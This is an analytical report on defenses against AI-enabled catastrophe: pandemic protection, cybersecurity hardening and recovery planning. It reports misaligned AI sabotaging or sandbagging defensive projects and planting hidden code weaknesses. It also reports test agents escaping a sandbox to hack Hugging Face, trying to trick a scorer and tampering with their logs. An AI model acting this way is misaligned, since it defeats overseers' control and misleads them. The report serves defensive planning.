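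In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), one of the scenario's creators, agreed that a friendly AI could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, but noted that every superintelligent AI in his scenario is misaligned. Nobody else would be developing the wearable devices that Buterin imagines fighting off infections in real time, and the misaligned AIs would sabotage them wherever that helped their plans. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made the same objection more generally in the comments, arguing that the best AIs would build all the defensive technology and be allied with one another, so they could fail to build anything that blocked a takeover, or build it badly. He thought more AI companies might not help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

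Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover risks, answered that sabotage could expose misaligned AIs. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts thought of a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what a missing project meant. The AIs could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. He compared this to OpenAI, which he thinks isn't putting serious effort into preventing concentration of power, though people don't agree that this proves bad intent.

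Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's staff have much more leverage over their own AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at the company wanted defensive technology and distrusted the AI. He had assumed the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees had doubts. So their disagreement is largely about whether the people in charge would be suspicious enough to check.

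Davidson's check seems better at catching missing projects than bad work. Experts can notice that nobody is stockpiling masks, but may not notice that a vaccine is less effective than it could be. Sabotage is therefore a bigger problem for complicated technology.

### Defenses that need no advanced AI

The sabotage objection is much weaker against defenses people can make and test without advanced AI. The table applies this to the main defenses. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

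| Defense | Need for advanced AI | Exposure to sabotage | When it has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | None | Low, since people can test samples themselves | Before an outbreak, ideally already in homes |
| Filters, glycol vapor, disinfectant | None | Low, if supplies are local | Supplies largely exist, but emergency plans don't |
| Screening of DNA orders | Helpful | Medium, since AI can disguise sequences or attack the software | Before an attacker places an order |
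| Wastewater sequencing | Helpful | Medium to high, since an AI could falsify results | Before the first release |
| Broad vaccines against whole virus families | Little for those already in trials | Low to medium | Years before, to allow for trials |
| New drugs and vaccines for a new pathogen | Probably large | High | Not possible in advance |

Moulange reports that several of the broad vaccines are in mid- or late-stage trials. He suggests giving them in advance to soldiers and essential workers, so that an attacker couldn't expect to bring society to a halt.

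The four pillars work less well against the threat in the last row, because the first three exist to provide time for the fourth. If misaligned AIs run the laboratories that would make the cure, respirators might keep people alive but the cure might never come. The extra time would still help if people could use it to shut the AIs down or develop drugs without them. It would help much less once the AIs had their own factories and drones, as in AI 2027. Physical defenses therefore help most against early takeover attempts, when AI systems still depend on human workers and could compromise only a few laboratories.

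Stockpiles also depend on Buterin's second precondition. Snyder-Beattie imagines essential workers waking up to find a respirator on the doorstep, which requires delivery systems to work during the emergency. An AI that could shut those systems down would leave the respirators in a warehouse. Handing them out in advance avoids this problem, but some people would lose theirs.

To protect against misaligned AI, defenses need to be in place before companies have AI systems design, test or buy them, which may be years before any attack. Kokotajlo raised this problem about AI tools for resisting persuasion. In his scenario, nobody can build them until 2028, and by then the leading AI may already be undermining whoever tries. Respirators need no new technology. Snyder-Beattie thinks a crash program could put all four pillars in place in about two and a half years, so one that began in late 2026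 would finish in the spring of 2029, more than a year before the fictional attack but after the leading AI could have started interfering. The simplest pieces should therefore come first.

The deadline for preventing misuse may be just as close. The most promising protection for open-weight models is to train them without dangerous data. Moulange says undoing this protection costs an attacker hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, and expects the cost to fall to thousands within two years.

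Buying respirators a year too early costs little. A $10 respirator with a 20-year shelf life loses 50 cents of its value in that year, which comes to about $170 million if everyone in the US has one. Waiting for AI to supply better defenses is riskier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long said that AI will probably kill everyone, argued in the same discussion that societies rarely build defenses ahead of a threat, and that even after COVID-19 governments didn't shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

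### Structural risk

Masks and filters do nothing about most structural risks, such as nuclear instability or races between AI companies, but they do help when structural pressures lead to a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Nobody intended the outbreak, and restraint by any one state or group wouldn't end the race, so this comes close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk. The Soviet Union came near to such a disaster without AI. According to Snyder-Beattie, its weapons program acquired bureaucratic interests, kept developing contagious weapons of doubtful strategic use, and had accidents, including a cloud of anthrax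 over Sverdlovsk. Respirators would save lives in a case like this and reduce the incentive to race for the weapons.

Defenses might also make such weapons less risky to use. A state that releases a contagious pathogen has to expect it to spread back to its own people, and Snyder-Beattie agrees that this is a strong reason not to use one. A government that had protected only its own people would have less to fear. Supplying respirators worldwide would avoid this problem, and he and Wiblin estimate that covering a billion essential workers would cost about $10 billion. National security budgets are the most likely source of money on that scale, but governments seldom spend them on protecting rivals.

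Monitoring how people use AI models and sharing the results among companies and governments could catch a terrorist, but it also gives whoever runs the system more power over everyone else. Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo shares the preference but says there is sometimes no choice, since societies can't give everyone body armor and have to catch murderers instead. There is more of a choice with airborne disease, where protection may cost only $10 a person. A funder can reasonably assume that masks have almost no effect on structural risk, but should consider that surveillance may make it worse.

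## Cybersecurity hardening of critical infrastructure

Fixing a vulnerability in a water plant's software prevents criminals, foreign states and rogue AI systems from exploiting it. But unlike a stockpiled respirator, software keeps changing, and each change can introduce new vulnerabilities, so operators have to keep hardening it.

### What hardening involves

Power companies, water systems and hospitals use ordinary computers for email, billing and patient records, and they use industrial controllers to open valves, switch circuits and run pumps. Both rely on software that thousands of other organizations also use, such as operating systems and open-source components. One fault in a shared component can expose a hospital and a power company at the same time.

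A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is the developer's repair. The simplest form of hardening is to install patches sooner. Another form is to write software in memory-safe languages. In older languages such as C, a small programming mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, so nobody has to find them later.

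Operators can also separate their networks, so that a malicious email opened in the billing office doesn't give an attacker a route to the pumps. Finally, they can limit the harm when other defenses fail by keeping a manual fallback, such as staff who know how to run the pumps by hand or nurses who can work from paper records.

### The same defenses against different attackers

Many core problems in AI safety involve a security failure, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI security*. Outside attackers can break into powerful systems or steal model weights, and a misaligned AI system can copy its own weights elsewhere or get around the controls meant to contain it. The table gives judgments of how far the four kinds of hardening carry over.

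| Measure | People using AI to attack | AI agent acting outside its authorization | Theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Closes known faults | Closes known faults | Helps if the AI company patches too |
| Memory-safe code | Removes a family of faults | Removes a family of faults | Helps if the AI company runs the same code |
| Separated networks | Limit how far an intruder gets | Limit how far the agent gets | Keep weights away from ordinary office machines |
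| Manual fallback | Keeps services running | Keeps services running | No effect |

Protecting AI model weights and protecting a water plant take similar skills but mostly need separate funding. Funding to rewrite a widely used open-source component helps both, but funding to separate a water plant's networks does nothing for an AI company. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends strong security around weights so that reckless groups can't steal and deploy unsafe systems, and recommends patching vulnerabilities to harden society against misuse.

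Hardening also protects less against an AI system that already works inside the organization. 80,000 Hours points out that such a system may have broader access than any single employee. Patches don't stop an agent that the operator has allowed to control the pumps. Separating networks still helps if the operator also limits what its own AI agents can reach.

### The espionage campaign and the simulated attacks

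In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing credentials and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic is the only source for these figures.

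The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, measures similar abilities in simulations. One simulation is a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

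According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed the second simulation because it got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial part, which suggests that the computers in between can protect a controller for a while.

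AISI's simulations had no active defenders, the attacker started inside the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results therefore show what current models can do to a poorly protected organization, but not how much hardening would reduce their success. AISI is adding defenses to its simulations. If it runs the same attack with and without them, it could measure the fraction of attacks that hardening stops, which is the number a funder most needs.

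### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large online repository of AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

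In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face reported that it had detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with public models. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack, according to SecurityBrief UK. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's staff therefore had to respond without knowing whether they faced a criminal using AI or an AI system acting on its own. This is probably the best evidence so far that one defense can work against both threats.

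The independent account comes from two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to Forlini, they concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

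METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been misbehaving for about two months. METR's chief scientist said that the AI tools he used for the analysis were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. METR's report is therefore good evidence about what happened that week and weaker evidence about how the behavior developed.

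Such behavior isn't confined to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 cases in which AI agents built by leading companies did things their users hadn't wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. AISI has reported an incident in its own tests, which covered seven models and 122 runs.

None of this shows that hardening would stop a takeover. The agents were pursuing a better score, and a system seeking power might wait longer and hide better. The agents also didn't attack a power grid or a hospital. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* quotes a statement in OpenAI's report that the agents broke into "hardened production environments". If that is accurate, a technology company's ordinary precautions weren't enough to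 keep the agents out, and few water utilities take as many.

OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI is also isolating its test environments and restricting their internet access. These were the most direct remedies and might have prevented the intrusion without any change at Hugging Face, but they do nothing about a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home. The same article says OpenAI will control access to model weights, which should help against both spies and rogue agents.

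### How the balance changes with scale

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In biology the attacker currently seems to have the advantage, but in software the answer may depend on how much effort both sides make. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model the search for zero days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system has $N$ vulnerabilities, the attacker's effort would find $A$ of them and the defender's would find $D$, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

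$$E[S]=\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

The first term is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share the defender has missed. The table gives the result for a system with 100 vulnerabilities.

| Attacker's effort | Zero days if the defender matches it | Zero days if the defender stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 81 |
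| 100 | 0 | 90 |

If both sides start with little effort and increase it equally, the attacker gains at first, because each side mostly finds faults that the other has missed. Once each side can find more than half of the faults, further increases help the defender, because few are left for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasions. A wall along half a border gives far less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go around it.

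Better AI tools for finding faults have the same effect as more effort by both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term result ambiguous. More effort may help attackers first, but if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same faults, which helps the defender. In the long run, defense should win if defenders can find most of their faults faster than programmers introduce new ones. The basic model assumes that programmers introduce no new faults.

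The formula also suggests that hardening may greatly reduce the risk from weak attackers but barely affect the risk from a far more capable one until it is nearly complete. Suppose operators have repaired 90 of the 100 faults. A criminal gang able to find five of the 100 would have half a zero day on average, while an AI system able to find them all would have ten. If operators repair nine more, the gang has a 5 percent chance of finding the last fault, but the AI system will still find it. For a funder who thinks misalignment is the dominant threat, the value of hardening may therefore depend on how capable an attacker they have in mind.

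Separating networks makes a successful attack less likely, because an attacker may then need a flaw in every barrier. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, for instance, exploited four zero-day vulnerabilities in Windows.

### Operators who can't keep up

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that reasoning about scale assumes defenders will invest. Many defenders won't, and the last column of the table shows the result. Murphy and Stone call these firms trailing-edge organizations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication and 19 percent had trained any staff in cybersecurity within the last year.

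Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been close to rational. Attacks needed skilled people, there were far more vulnerable firms than trained attackers, and many firms weren't worth a criminal's time. AI lowers the cost of an attack. At an illustrative $50 an hour, the 20 hours of expert work in AISI's 32-step attack would cost $1,000, so a criminal wouldn't try it on a clinic that might yield $500. An attempt by an AI model costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Cheaper models often fail partway, but at $1.19 per attempt a criminal can afford hundreds of failures.

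Attackers will probably have tools similar to those of defenders after a few months. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that newer AISI tests found a lag of about four months overall and seven on the 32-step attack. Safeguards on closed models won't help much once attackers can use open ones that are nearly as good.

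Finding faults faster doesn't help an operator who can't repair them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a fault as closed once the defender finds it. If defenders find 90 of 100 faults but operators install only a third of the patches, 30 faults are closed, and an attacker who finds 90% of all faults has 63 to use instead of 9. Attackers can also learn where a fault is from its published patch. Murphy and Stone expect AI to let attackers exploit faults sooner, so even patching as fast as today's best defenders wouldn't be enough.

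Old industrial equipment is even harder to patch. Controllers can run for decades, sometimes on software that no longer gets updates, and an operator can't stop a turbine every two weeks to install patches. The main protections are then separating networks and being able to run the equipment manually. Both need trained staff, whom small utilities often lack.

### Rewriting code and giving defenders a head start

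Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage may not matter much to a funder. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the goal in either case is to push the balance further toward defense.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a "Great Refactor" in which AI would translate existing software into memory-safe languages. Unlike a search for individual faults, this reduces $N$, the number of faults to find. If memory-safe languages prevented 60 of the 100 faults in the earlier example, an attacker who finds 90 percent of the faults, against a defender who finds 10 percent, would have about 32 zero days instead of 81. The operator wouldn't have to find the faults but would still have to install the new version.

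Murphy and Stone note that bug fixes and security rewrites can introduce new vulnerabilities. The sabotage objection from the debate over AI 2027 also applies to rewrites, since a misaligned AI system translating code that millions of machines use could plant a hidden weakness in all of them. Testers can check that the old and new programs behave alike on ordinary inputs, but they may miss a weakness that only a rare input triggers.

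Another approach is to give defenders early access to the strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. According to 80,000 Hours, the company delayed public release and worked with a small number of partners to scan critical infrastructure and repair the faults. It released a public version eight weeks later, and within days the US government forced it to disable that version on national security grounds. An eight-week head start helps organizations that can repair their systems in that time, but many trailing-edge organizations probably can't.

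Some evidence suggests that such access works for capable teams. In a two-week project, AISI staff used several leading models to look for errors in a test version of their own platform. They fixed several errors, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Murphy and Stone report that Google used AI to find a fault that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that Google's engineers fixed it before release.

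Cybersecurity as a whole isn't neglected. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast of $213 billion in worldwide spending for 2025, so another $10 million would add about 0.005 percent. Philanthropic grants have a much stronger case when they fund work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as rewriting widely used free software components or helping small utilities that can't afford security staff. Companies also bear few of the costs of a breach to their customers, which is an argument for regulation as well as grants.

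### Structural risk and dependence on a few suppliers

Hardening power, water and hospitals doesn't slow a race between AI companies or stop a government from abusing AI, but it could make conflict between states less likely. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the view that states feel more threatened, and more tempted to strike first, when attack is easier than defense. They also note that some scholars think an advantage for attackers in cyberspace can support stability elsewhere, so hardening's effect on the risk of conflict is uncertain.

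Security work on AI itself has a clearer benefit than hardening infrastructure. 80,000 Hours points out that countries can't easily agree to limit AI if they can't check what the others are building, and checking requires secure chips and data centers. But securing those is different work from hardening a hospital, and a funder shouldn't credit one with the benefits of the other.

The cheapest way to protect many small operators is often to move them onto the systems of a few large companies, which can afford far better security. This could make ordinary breaches rarer but a catastrophe more likely. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run their own systems and each has a 2 percent chance a year of a crippling attack. An average of 20 fail each year, but they almost never fail together. If they all use one supplier with a 0.5 percent chance of failure, the average falls to five, but in one year out of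 200 all 1,000 fail at once. For a funder concerned with catastrophes, the shared supplier may be worse. Even large suppliers can be breached. In 2023, attackers affiliated with the Chinese government broke into Microsoft, and a US government review partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture.

AI tools for defense create a similar dependence. A few companies decide who gets early access, and the disabling of Anthropic's public model showed that a government can withdraw a tool with little warning. Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders, because a commercial model may refuse to examine material that looks like an attack. Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers and advises other defenders to have such a model ready beforehand, but attackers can download the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and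 colleagues warns that developing AI for defense may also speed up offense, so a program that pays for stronger cyber models could add to the threat it is meant to reduce.

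## Societal resilience and recovery after a catastrophe

Hardening makes attacks less likely to succeed, but some will still succeed. Resilience therefore also covers the response, such as keeping hospitals open, feeding people whose supplies have run out, and rebuilding. These measures look unusually robust because a family without food or power needs the same help whether a terrorist, a misaligned AI system or a solar storm caused the shortage. But whether that help lasts depends on whether the cause has stopped.

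### Adapting to AI that people already have

Most proposals for managing advanced AI try to control what developers build and who gets it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that this will get harder as training gets cheaper. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The more groups can afford to train a dangerous model, the more likely one of them is to release it without safeguards. Developers also can't foresee everything their models will do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that people can get much more out of a finished model by giving it more computing time, better tools or restricted data.

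Adaptation means reducing the expected harm from AI by changing other parts of society, while taking as fixed what AI can do and who has it. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event occurs, and wider damage follows. Controls on AI models act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defense makes that use less likely to cause a first harmful event, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

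One of their examples is election manipulation. Suppose anyone can download a model that makes convincing fake videos of politicians.

- **Use:** A group sends voters fake videos tailored to each of them. To avoid this, governments can make election interference a crime, and social media companies can require proof that a human is behind each account.
- **Initial harm:** Voters believe something false, such as the wrong date for the vote. To defend against this, camera makers can attach a record of where an image came from, and platforms can label fakes.
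- **Impact:** The result doesn't reflect what voters wanted, and people stop trusting elections. As a remedy, officials can investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote, as Germany and Malawi have done.

Some defenses have side effects. Once people expect fakes, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one.

Adaptation isn't always robust. None of these measures would help in a pandemic, for example. But measures that act later on the path to harm tend to cover more causes. A criminal law deters people who fear prison, but not foreign agents or AI systems, while rerunning an election works no matter who made the fake videos. A hospital's backup generator works whether a cyberattack or a storm cut the power. The drawback is that these later measures don't prevent the first harm.

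In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) note the possible objection that urging society to become resilient can make AI seem inevitable and shift responsibility from the companies that release it to the people who have to adjust. They respond by assessing companies as well, and tried their method on Microsoft's public documents.

### Measuring resilience

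Efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and mostly untested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many measures are at an early stage, and most of the evidence that they work comes from other fields, such as disaster relief. That evidence also shows how one weak system can undermine another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that it is hard to prepare for incidents nobody has foreseen.

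*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a country's resilience with public figures, sorted into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a country easier to harm, such as a shortage of hospital beds. Coping capacity covers what is available right after a shock, such as medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as screening DNA orders.

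Gandhi and colleagues applied their indicators to Australia, which has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only 15 percent of Australia's government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024, but the country ranks second in the world for disease surveillance. Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score because they had no baseline for judging whether such figures are good enough. Some of their indicators are also loose, such as using the number of software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals.

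The framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI but concluded that the necessary definitions were still underdeveloped. A country could therefore do well on every indicator and still be unprepared for a misaligned AI system.

### Food without sunlight or industry

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit research group, treats the likelier global catastrophes as a "basket of risks" and looks for ways to recover from all of them, starting with food. Many catastrophes would kill most of their victims by starvation, so one plan for producing food can cover several of them, and might also cover catastrophes nobody has thought of.

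*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how a severe pandemic could lead to famine even if crops are unharmed. Power company workers fall ill, die or stay home, so nobody repairs storm damage and small blackouts spread. Power stations shut down automatically, and there aren't enough staff to restart them. Phones, water and fuel supplies then fail, so spare parts can't reach the grid and food can't reach the cities. A solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack or a nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere could also cut off the power.

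Without industry, farmers would lose fertilizer, pesticides and fuel. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest fertilizing fields with wood ash, planting more peas and beans, and using animals to pull vehicles. They calculate that even preindustrial yields could feed everyone, although many people would have to move closer to the food or grow more of it nearby.

If a catastrophe takes down the internet, people will need another way to hear about the recovery plan. Denkenberger and colleagues propose spending about $5 million on ten radio stations that can transmit across oceans and on 4,000 receivers, each connected to a laptop and a printer, all with backup power. About 80 percent of the world's population could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The first message would be that there is a plan and no need to panic.

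Governments would also have to keep working. Continuity of government means plans for who takes charge, and from where, if leaders die or lose their offices and communications. This matters for food because someone needs the authority to move people from cities to farms. Denkenberger and colleagues want governments to negotiate such plans beforehand and warn that the knowledge can disappear when officials leave.

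After a catastrophe that blocks the sun, people would need different foods. Smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could darken the sky for years, and the world stores only about half a year's food. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the people who survived the war itself would die if the darkness lasted five years. But most factories would still work, and they could turn wood fiber into sugar or grow bacteria on natural gas for protein. People could also farm seaweed and mushrooms.

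### Comparing preparation with AI safety

Both papers compare preparation with research on AGI safety, and both find that at least the first spending on preparation is probably the better buy. They measure how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar saves. The calculation for loss of industry is roughly

$$\text{Value per dollar}\approx\frac{P\times T\times L\times m}{C}$$

where *P* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *T* the number of years the preparation lasts, *L* the share of humanity's long-term potential that the catastrophe would destroy, *m* the fraction of that loss that preparation prevents, and *C* the cost. Each input is a range, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from the ranges. The 2021 paper has two sets of inputs. One uses Denkenberger's estimates and a poll at a conference on effective altruism, and the other comes from his co-author Anders Sandberg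 of Oxford. The table gives the averages for a global loss of industry.

| Input | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years of protection | 25 | 20 |
| Long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% |
| Fraction of the loss prevented | 40% | 3% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying these averages, a simplification of the actual method, gives an estimate that preparation would save about 0.5 percent of humanity's long-term potential on the first set and 0.004 percent on the second. The estimates per dollar differ by a factor of about 200. The largest part of that difference comes from *m*, the fraction prevented, which nobody has been able to test.

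Both papers adapt an older model for AI safety. In the 2022 version, about 500 researchers will be working on AGI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, each costing $6 million over a career, and doubling their work would avert 3 percent of the bad outcomes. The 3 percent is also a guess, with a range from 0.1 to 10 percent. The next table shows the ratio of preparation's cost-effectiveness to that of AI safety in each paper, and the reported confidence that preparation is more cost-effective.

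| Inputs | First dollar spent now | Last dollar of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of industry, Denkenberger and poll | 5,000 times (over 99%) | 20 times (88%) |
| Loss of industry, Sandberg | 20 times (99%) | 0.05 times (50%) |
| Loss of sunlight, survey | 400 times (98%) | 6 times (84%) |
| Loss of sunlight, Sandberg | 100 times (99%) | 4 times (93%) |

The first dollar looks so effective mainly because the field is tiny. The papers assume that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, as in the model used earlier for biology and AI. People had spent less than $100,000 directly on preparing for loss of industry, so on that assumption the first dollar of a $30 million program does about 300 times as much good as the last.

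The percentages can mislead a funder who wants the most good on average. On Sandberg's inputs for loss of industry, the last dollar spent on resilience is as likely as not to beat AI safety, yet AI safety is 20 times better on average. Its estimates vary more, and a small chance of a very large benefit raises their average. Denkenberger and colleagues think the percentages are probably more reliable than the ratios, since a few extreme draws can change the ratios a lot. But a funder who ignores those draws leaves out the cases in which the money does the most good.

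Denkenberger and colleagues also have a stake in the result. Denkenberger and one of his three co-authors work at ALLFED, which has done nearly all of the existing work on resilient foods and would presumably receive some of the new money. For the 2022 survey, ALLFED wrote to 32 researchers, and four of the eight who replied were its affiliates, including two of the paper's authors. Denkenberger and colleagues disclose all this and warn that it probably favors resilient foods. They add that two of them have also published on AGI safety. Sandberg's inputs are a partial check, since he isn't at ALLFED, but he is a co-author. In its summary of the paper, ALLFED concludes that resilient foods should be a top priority. Denkenberger and colleagues are more modest in a draft of the 2021 paper, where they write that AGI safety is more important overall and should get more money in total.

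The arrival of AGI would also cut the benefits short. Denkenberger and colleagues expect it either to destroy humanity or to provide much better ways of surviving a famine. In Sandberg's inputs for loss of sunlight, preparation lasts about 75 years on average. A funder who expects AGI in ten years should count only about ten of those years, which makes preparation roughly 7.5 times less valuable. If the estimate for AI safety stayed the same, the last dollar spent on preparation would lose its advantage, but the first would still be about 13 times better than AI safety.

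Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that resilient food is a hedge against AI catastrophe. The papers treat famine and AI as competing priorities and don't count any reduction in AI risk as a benefit of resilient food. At most, the numbers show that preparing for famine is neglected.

### Whether the cause stops

Recovery measures do the most good when the cause of the catastrophe has stopped. For example, an error by an AI system could shut down a power grid, and engineers could then switch off the AI and restart the grid. A terrorist group might release a pathogen once and then get caught. The disease would go on spreading, but nobody would be trying to obstruct the recovery.

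Producing food without sunlight could be most useful against a structural risk. If AI made nuclear deterrence less stable, an example Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave in 2019, it could lead to a nuclear war that nobody wanted. After the war ended, a plan for producing sugar from wood would help the survivors through the years of darkness.

An AI system that has taken power and wants to keep it is different because it can respond to the recovery. If people survived one pathogen, it could release another. It could jam the emergency radio network, or imitate an official's voice on it to send people away from the food. Printed instructions, seeds and hand tools that people already have at home would be harder to interfere with, but they wouldn't remove the AI from power. Denkenberger and colleagues assume in their comparison that an AGI catastrophe would probably cause extinction or permanently destroy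 humanity's potential.

Preparation could still help against misalignment in two ways. First, a takeover attempt might fail after doing a lot of damage, leaving survivors to rebuild without an opponent. Second, people might deliberately cut off electricity worldwide to stop a rogue AGI, a possibility Denkenberger and colleagues mention. Governments would be very unlikely to do this if they expected most of their citizens to starve, so a plan for feeding people without industry makes the option less terrible and the threat of using it more believable. A shutdown would work only while the AI depended on the public grid, so governments would have to agree to act before the AI had built its own power supply or persuaded them not to.

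Suppose, as before, that misalignment accounts for 60 percent of the total risk, misuse for 30 and structural risk for 10. Suppose also that the cause of the catastrophe stops in 10 percent of the misalignment cases, 90 percent of the misuse cases and half of the structural ones, and that preparation prevents a fifth of the lasting harm in those cases. Sandberg assumed a fifth for food after a nuclear war, and the other numbers are illustrative. Preparation then removes 1.2 percentage points of misalignment risk, 5.4 of misuse risk and 1 of structural risk. Together these make up 7.6 percent of the total risk, about half as much as biosecurity removed in the earlier example. Most of the reduction comes from misuse, so a funder who thinks misalignment accounts for 90 percent of the risk would see much less value in preparation.

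### Slow loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any disaster to recover from, as in the third example that Bernardi and colleagues work through. Companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem faster or better, and nobody intends harm. The systems' work then becomes too complicated for people to check, so institutions use other AI systems to audit it. Eventually AI makes most of the important decisions without effective human oversight.

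Stored food and backup radios don't help against this threat because nothing breaks down, and the measures that might help are specific to it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest barring AI from certain high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs, and requiring human approval for other decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. As a remedy, they suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important positions, as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers.

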